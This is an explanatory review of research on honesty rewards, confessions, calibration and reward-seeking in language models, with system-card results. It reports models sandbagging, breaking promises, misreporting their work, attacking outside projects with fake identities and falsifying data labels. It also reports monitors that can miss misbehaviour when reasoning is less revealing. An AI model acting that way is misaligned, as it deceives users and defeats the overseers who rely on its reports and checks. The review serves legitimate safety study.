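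Barak and colleagues later compared confessions from before and after a newer, somewhat better round of training. For each evaluation, they gave a separate judge a definition of the misbehaviour and had it sort the confessions into five categories, from a clear admission that the misbehaviour broke an instruction to an explicit denial. Training changed little when the model had behaved well, since even the untrained model mostly said so or didn't mention the misbehaviour. When the model had misbehaved, the trained version was significantly more likely to admit breaking an instruction and less likely to write that it was unsure whether the misbehaviour had happened.

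The reports became more useful, but the model did not necessarily become more honest. A confession that expresses uncertainty about misconduct may be careless rather than deceptive, and training may have taught the model to check its answers more thoroughly. The ordinary training tasks gave it no obvious reason to lie in a confession, so the reward may have had little dishonesty to correct. A stronger test would use a situation where the untrained model gives false confessions and measure whether training makes them true.

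Results also varied between evaluations. In the test for *sandbagging*, where the model deliberately answers questions wrong, full confessions appeared to become less common after training. Barak and colleagues read these cases and found that most were borderline. The model admitted to giving wrong answers but did not explicitly say that it had done so to avoid the consequences of a high score, and this motive is what a developer would find hardest to infer from the answers themselves.

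### Confessions and visible reasoning

Developers can also look for misconduct by reading the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before answering. In the word-count example, the reasoning already contained the plan to approximate the counts. Barak and colleagues consider the two methods complementary. Training rewards confessions for honesty, but it shapes the reasoning only as far as the reasoning helps with the task. OpenAI found that confessions still worked when the model answered without writing reasoning, so they might remain useful if future models reason in a form that people can't read. The confessing model also has access to its internal activations from writing the answer, while a monitor that reads the text does not. Barak and colleagues have not yet measured how much this access helps.

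A confession, however, has a fixed format and mainly covers the instructions that the model lists, while the model's reasoning can reveal a problem that nobody thought to ask about. In a first comparison, Barak and colleagues gave a monitor the model's reasoning, its confession or both, and measured how well the monitor detected certain properties of the model's behaviour. In many cases the monitor did worse with the confession than with the reasoning, though in some cases the confession improved detection. Many of these tests checked whether a hint or a bias influenced the answer, which is not the kind of wrongdoing that confessions are meant to report. A comparison on reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, would be more informative.

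### A report written along with the answer

An independent experiment from late 2026 shows that a separate place for admissions may not be enough. Rocchia (2026), in *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 100 logs of an agent's work. In each log, the agent ran a narrow query, then a broader one whose results never came back. The user then asked a question that only the broader query could answer. To reply faithfully, the model had to say that the data was missing. The model could recognize the problem, since it answered correctly every time Rocchia asked directly whether any results were missing.

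In one condition, the model had to add a structured record to its answer, with a section for anything unresolved. There was no special training and no reward for honesty. The record mentioned the missing results in only 29% of cases, compared with 5% for a simpler record without that section. In 71%, it declared that nothing remained open. A second run gave nearly the same figures, and Rocchia used it to compare each record with the answer beside it:

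| Answer | Cases | Record mentioned the missing results |
|---|---|---|
| Left out the problem | 70 | 0 |
| Mentioned the problem | 30 | 30 |

The record never disclosed anything that the answer had left out. The comparison was exploratory. Language models did the coding, but a human check agreed with them in 46 of 48 cases on whether an answer mentioned the problem. Adding "Be honest in your response." to the prompt had a much larger effect on the answers, reducing the share that left out the problem from 73% to 9%.

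OpenAI's model had been trained with a reward for accuracy and wrote its confession after the answer, in response to a separate request, while Rocchia's wrote both together. Any of these differences could explain the contrast, so Rocchia's experiment neither replicates OpenAI's nor contradicts it. The result does suggest that a developer should check how often confessions reveal something the answer concealed, because a confession that only repeats what the answer admits gives the reader no new information.

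### Acting on what a model admits

An accurate confession does not change the original answer, so the word-count letter still has the wrong counts and a user who sees only the answer is misled. OpenAI describes confessions as a way to reveal bad behaviour, not prevent it, and sees their main use as monitoring models during training and after release.

ML Safety Newsletter warns that penalizing an answer when the model confesses to misconduct in it could make confessions less reliable, because it would select for dishonest, malicious models as well as honest, benign ones. Since the penalty would apply only to misconduct that the model admits, training could raise the reward by making either the misconduct or the admission rarer, and the reward alone would not distinguish the two. Lie detectors have the same problem. Cundy and Gleave's GRPO models could increase their reward by telling the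 truth or by telling lies that went undetected.

OpenAI rewards the answer and the confession separately, but the same weights produce both, so training one could still affect the other. *Split Personality Training* (2026) separates the weights too. It trains an honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of added weights that is switched off while the main model writes its answer. Training the reporter therefore cannot make the main model less capable, but it also cannot make the main model's answers more honest.

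## What models learn from honesty rewards, 2025 to 2026

An honesty reward depends on what a model writes, and models that have learned different things can write the same words. A model's stated 90% confidence may come from detecting that its answer is right, from having learned how often it succeeds on similar questions, or from how strongly it favours one answer. Similarly, a model may admit to cheating every time it cheats, or only when there are signs that a grader will check. Models that differ in these ways could earn the same reward in training but behave differently afterwards.

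### What trained confidence tracks

Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten open models to predict, before answering, their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic. The target for each question was the probability that the original model assigned to the correct option. Supervised training adjusted a small set of added weights and a linear probe of the model's activations to reduce the squared difference between the prediction and the target. That loss has the same optimum as a Brier-score reward, but the study doesn't show whether reinforcement learning would teach a model the same thing.

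Yax and colleagues tested the models on topics left out of training, such as philosophy and ophthalmology. The average correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.04 before training and 0.73 afterwards. Confidence was measured from percentages the models wrote before training and from the probe afterwards, so the change in measurement may explain part of the gain.

They then compared the trained confidence with *output consistency*, which measures how strongly a model concentrates its probability on one option. For a question with $M$ options, where the model gives option $a$ a probability of $p_a$, it is

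$$C = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}, \qquad H = -\sum_a p_a \log p_a$$

$H$ is the entropy of the model's answers. Consistency is 1 when all the probability is on one option and 0 when every option is equally likely. Suppose a question asks for the capital of Australia and offers four cities:

| Canberra | Sydney | Each of the other two | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 1% | 1% | 0.97 | 0.88 |
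| 1% | 97% | 1% | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 25% | 25% | 25% | 0.25 | 0.00 |

The first two rows have the same consistency because the formula doesn't depend on which option is correct. A confidence score based on consistency would warn a user about the guess in the third row but not about the consistent mistake in the second. Asking the model again wouldn't help, because it would answer "Sydney" about 97 times in 100.

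On academic and medical questions, the trained confidence correlated more strongly with consistency than with accuracy. For Qwen3.5-9B on medical questions, the correlations were 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The predicted accuracy never fell below 25%, the accuracy of random guessing, even on questions where the model almost always chose the same wrong option. On arithmetic, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

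Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to distance from the training data. The arithmetic test used multiplication by one-digit numbers, after training on multiplication by longer numbers and on addition and subtraction. The other tests used separate subjects. When models trained on arithmetic predicted their accuracy on academic or medical questions, their confidence again followed consistency. The further an individual question was from the training questions, the less confidence followed accuracy and the more it followed consistency.

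In the academic and medical training runs, confidence first followed consistency. Later it came to match accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but not on the test questions. Yax and colleagues compare the consistency signal to first-person knowledge, since the model is reading its own internal state, and the accuracy signal to the third-person knowledge of an observer who has watched the model answer similar questions.

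The arithmetic results have another possible explanation. The training set contained 108,000 calculations, so the adjusted model may have learned to calculate better than the original. It could then predict the original model's mistakes by working out the correct answers, which it couldn't do for unfamiliar medical facts.

Consistency is still useful, because a model that knows a subject well is usually right when it strongly favours one answer, but less so the more errors it makes consistently. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models 100 trivia questions and sampled three further answers to each. All three samples repeated the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight, though these counts are too small to estimate a general rate. The models' written confidence in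 their answers separated right from wrong much better than agreement did, with AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 against 0.765 and 0.790. Written confidence can therefore contain information that a few repeated answers don't, at least on familiar trivia.

Confidence that follows consistency is close to RLMF's faithful calibration, since it reflects how settled the model's belief is, whether or not the belief is true. If RLCR's confidence scores also followed consistency, that may help explain why they still ranked answers fairly well on unfamiliar tasks even though their overall level was wrong, but nobody measured consistency in that experiment.

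Predicting broader kinds of behaviour seems to transfer poorly too. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) describes four base models that learned to predict their own behaviour from records of it. Learning to predict how often they do something under given conditions didn't help the models predict their response to a particular prompt, or vice versa. The fine-tuning also changed their behaviour, so a prediction could fit a model before fine-tuning better than after it.

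### Behaving for the grader

A model can also learn about the process that scores it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, calls a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader may be a reward model, a test or a monitor. If the grader rewards honesty, an honest model and a reward-seeking one both tell the truth, so their behaviour doesn't distinguish them. The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs about the grader and measured whether their behaviour changed to match.

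To teach models a new grader preference, the researchers fine-tuned them on invented articles, memos and papers that presented it as a fact. Putting the preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but models sometimes recognize this as a test. One model reasoned that it should choose the users' preference because graders would reward that choice. The coding-style experiments used about 4,600 documents, or 10 million tokens, for each party's preference. The documents never showed a model acting on the preference, because the trained model could have learned to imitate it.

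If the documents said only that the grader rewarded double quotes in code, the model might infer that users like them too and adopt them for the users' sake. The documents therefore also described a second party with the opposite preference. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewarded double quotes and OpenAI's leadership preferred single quotes, while another copy learned the reverse. Comparing the two copies shows which party influences the model more.

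For honesty, the researchers used a task in which a model has to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but needs that tool to finish its coding work. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and a leadership that demands honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences. Højmark and colleagues applied both sets to two checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run that OpenAI used to improve o3's capabilities. The table gives the share of about 300 attempts in which the model broke its promise:

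| Checkpoint | Grader wants completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader wants honesty, leadership wants completion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it learned anything from the documents, so the belief that the grader wanted the task completed didn't make it dishonest. Its behaviour changed when it learned from documents that the grader wanted honesty, even though the same documents described leaders who wanted the task done.

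Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint more honest, possibly because they drew attention to promises in general. That effect may also have contributed to the late checkpoint's 9%, so the differences in the last column are better evidence than any single rate. A second test, which pressured the model to falsify regulatory reports, also showed a small difference for the early checkpoint and a large one for the late checkpoint.

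### What the belief experiment can show

The two copies of each checkpoint differed only in their documents, so the experiment is good evidence that the documents caused the difference in honesty. It is less clear why the difference grew during training, since later checkpoints might simply absorb documents better. The coding-style experiments help check this possibility, because they also set users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law against each other. Over four checkpoints, the grader's influence grew, while the differences between the other parties stayed small or changed comparatively little. The honesty experiment compared only the grader with the leadership, so it lacks this check.

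The method also did reasonably well on models with known tendencies. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b that cheats on coding tests. In one comparison of coding styles, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 points for that model and 33 for the original. The method was less successful with a model that Højmark and colleagues trained to please users. That model still leaned slightly towards the grader's preference on three of four tests. They think the training was too weak, and warn that a null result could come from badly designed documents as easily as from a model that doesn't seek reward.

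All the evidence for a rise during training comes from one run of one model family. The checkpoints had not gone through safety training, so the 87% doesn't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. Fine-tuning on the documents may also have changed more than the intended beliefs. The experiment can't show whether a model seeks the grader's approval as an end or as a means to something else, since both would produce the same behaviour.

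Although the run was meant to improve capabilities and did not test an honesty reward, the result shows how such a reward could mislead a developer. The late checkpoint would presumably score well once it learned that the grader checked for honesty, but that score wouldn't show whether it would keep a promise when the grader checked only the finished code.

Anthropic has found related signs in its own models, according to Højmark and colleagues. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's activations detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, steering the activations away from the representation of a grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. Awareness of a grader is weaker evidence than the promise test, because a model can know about a grader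 without trying to satisfy it.

A grader that mistakenly marks sincere answers wrong could also put a model's honesty in conflict with its reward. Training would make those answers less likely and may weaken the habit of answering sincerely. A model that foresaw this could try to protect its honesty by giving the answer the grader expected instead of the one it believed right. But if the grader accepted that answer, the update would reinforce a dishonest answer and could weaken the honesty the model was trying to protect.

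### GPT-5's reward for admitting failure

Developers disclose much less about the rewards behind their products than academic researchers do about small models, but OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) is unusually specific about one reward. Because the earlier o3 model sometimes reported actions it had not taken, OpenAI gave GPT-5 Thinking tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Some coding tasks lacked network access or necessary hardware. In other tasks, search tools returned errors, or a user asked about an image that wasn't there. Like OpenAI's later confession training, this reward applies to the model's account of its own work, but here the admission is part of the main answer.

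| Test | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers on coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% | 64% |
| Deceptive answers when browsing tools are broken | 61% | 11% | 82% |
| Deceptive answers about a missing image | 87% | 9% | 90% |
| Failure to abstain on AbstentionBench | 56% | 47% | 16% |

The first three tests closely resemble the training tasks. AbstentionBench covers a wider range of unanswerable or poorly specified questions, and the improvement there was much smaller. This could mean the model mainly learned to recognize the kinds of obstacles it met in training. But AbstentionBench also measures something different, which may explain part of the gap. The last row is 100% minus the recall OpenAI reports, so it doesn't show how often the model declined questions it could have answered.

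OpenAI also looked for deception in a large set of conversations representative of real use. A monitor that read the models' reasoning flagged 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5 Thinking's. On an internal test set, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct and it caught 84% of the deceptive cases. The lower rate for GPT-5 Thinking suggests that the improvement extended beyond the artificial tasks. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the reward for admitting failure, because GPT-5 Thinking is a different model from o3 and its training also targeted hallucinations and sycophancy.

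OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal. In a test on fixed conversations, the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's faster model. Some improvement on this test would be expected if it used a grader similar to the one used for the reward. Early trials with real users are better evidence that sycophancy also fell in ordinary use. In those trials, sycophantic responses fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

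### Hallucination and abstention in released models

OpenAI measured hallucinations with automatic graders that had web access. With browsing on, GPT-5 Thinking gave 78% fewer responses with a major factual error than o3 did on prompts typical of ChatGPT use. On two public sets of prompts that call for long answers, it made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3, with or without browsing. Its advantage was far smaller on SimpleQA without web access, possibly because a long answer lets a model leave out facts it is unsure of, while a SimpleQA question requires a particular fact or an admission of ignorance.

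The first two columns below are OpenAI's figures, and the other two follow from them:

| Model on SimpleQA | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong answers as a share of all questions it didn't get right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 89% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 99% |
| GPT-5 Thinking mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 33% |

GPT-5 Thinking Mini made about a third as many errors as o4-mini and gave almost as many correct answers, so most of its abstentions evidently replaced wrong answers. GPT-5 Thinking answered far more questions correctly, but when it didn't have the right answer, it usually gave a wrong one instead of abstaining. It is unclear why the smaller model learned to abstain so much more often, and this comparison doesn't show whether a particular reward caused the difference.

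Claude Fable 5 also knew a lot but was worse at abstaining when it didn't know the answer. *Behold Mythos!*, a June 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, reports the model's results on AA-Omniscience, a test from Artificial Analysis. Fable 5 ranked first for factual recall but only 15th on the measure of how often a model answers wrongly instead of admitting ignorance. It still had the best overall score because that score balances the two.

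Anthropic described the level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5, which shares Fable 5's underlying model, as low and similar to Opus 4.8's. That assessment combines deception with other problems, such as cooperating with misuse. It measures something different from the hallucination ranking, so a model can do well on one and less well on the other.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment work at every stage of training, from the choice of pretraining data to the grading of answers in reinforcement learning. OpenAI also trained the model on many examples of how to apply the Model Spec, the company's principles for model behaviour. Training penalized cheating and unauthorized actions.

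On coding tasks chosen to provoke dishonesty, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. When a search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to mention this ten times as often as Astra did. Both comparisons used the highest reasoning effort and left out the standard instructions that OpenAI adds to its products to prevent such deception. Astra also made substantially fewer factual errors than Sol on conversations in which users had reported errors by earlier models. These conversations are harder than average, so the results don't measure how often either model makes errors in ordinary use.

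None of these results can isolate the effect of an honesty reward, because so much changed at once. Isolating it would require comparing two models whose training differed only in the reward, as *TruthRL* did with binary and ternary rewards on a much smaller model.

OpenAI also replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with both models. A monitor flagged low-severity misbehaviour in 19.5% of Sol's runs and 13.6% of Astra's, and the categories that decreased included deception and concealed uncertainty. More serious flags fell from 73 for Sol to 34 for Astra. OpenAI identified misbehaviour from the models' reasoning, and its other tests found that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. Part of the decrease could therefore come from the monitor missing more of Astra's misbehaviour.

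Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being in a test in 9.6% of these runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI kept only the tasks where neither model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. Test awareness is therefore less likely to explain the whole improvement, though it can be present without appearing in a model's reasoning.

Outside evaluators found dishonesty that depended heavily on the situation. AISI gave Astra difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment. In some runs, Astra attacked outside software projects, including by using fake identities to deceive their developers. It showed this kind of behaviour in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and AISI could not tell how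 much this affected its actions.

Apollo Research gave Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. Astra falsified none in 20,000 further runs whose prompts explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause. When questioned about earlier falsification, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims or withheld a correction. Across Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned that it might be under evaluation in 41% of samples at one reasoning setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour gave little evidence for or against Astra's alignment, both because of these mentions and because Apollo had only three days for testing.
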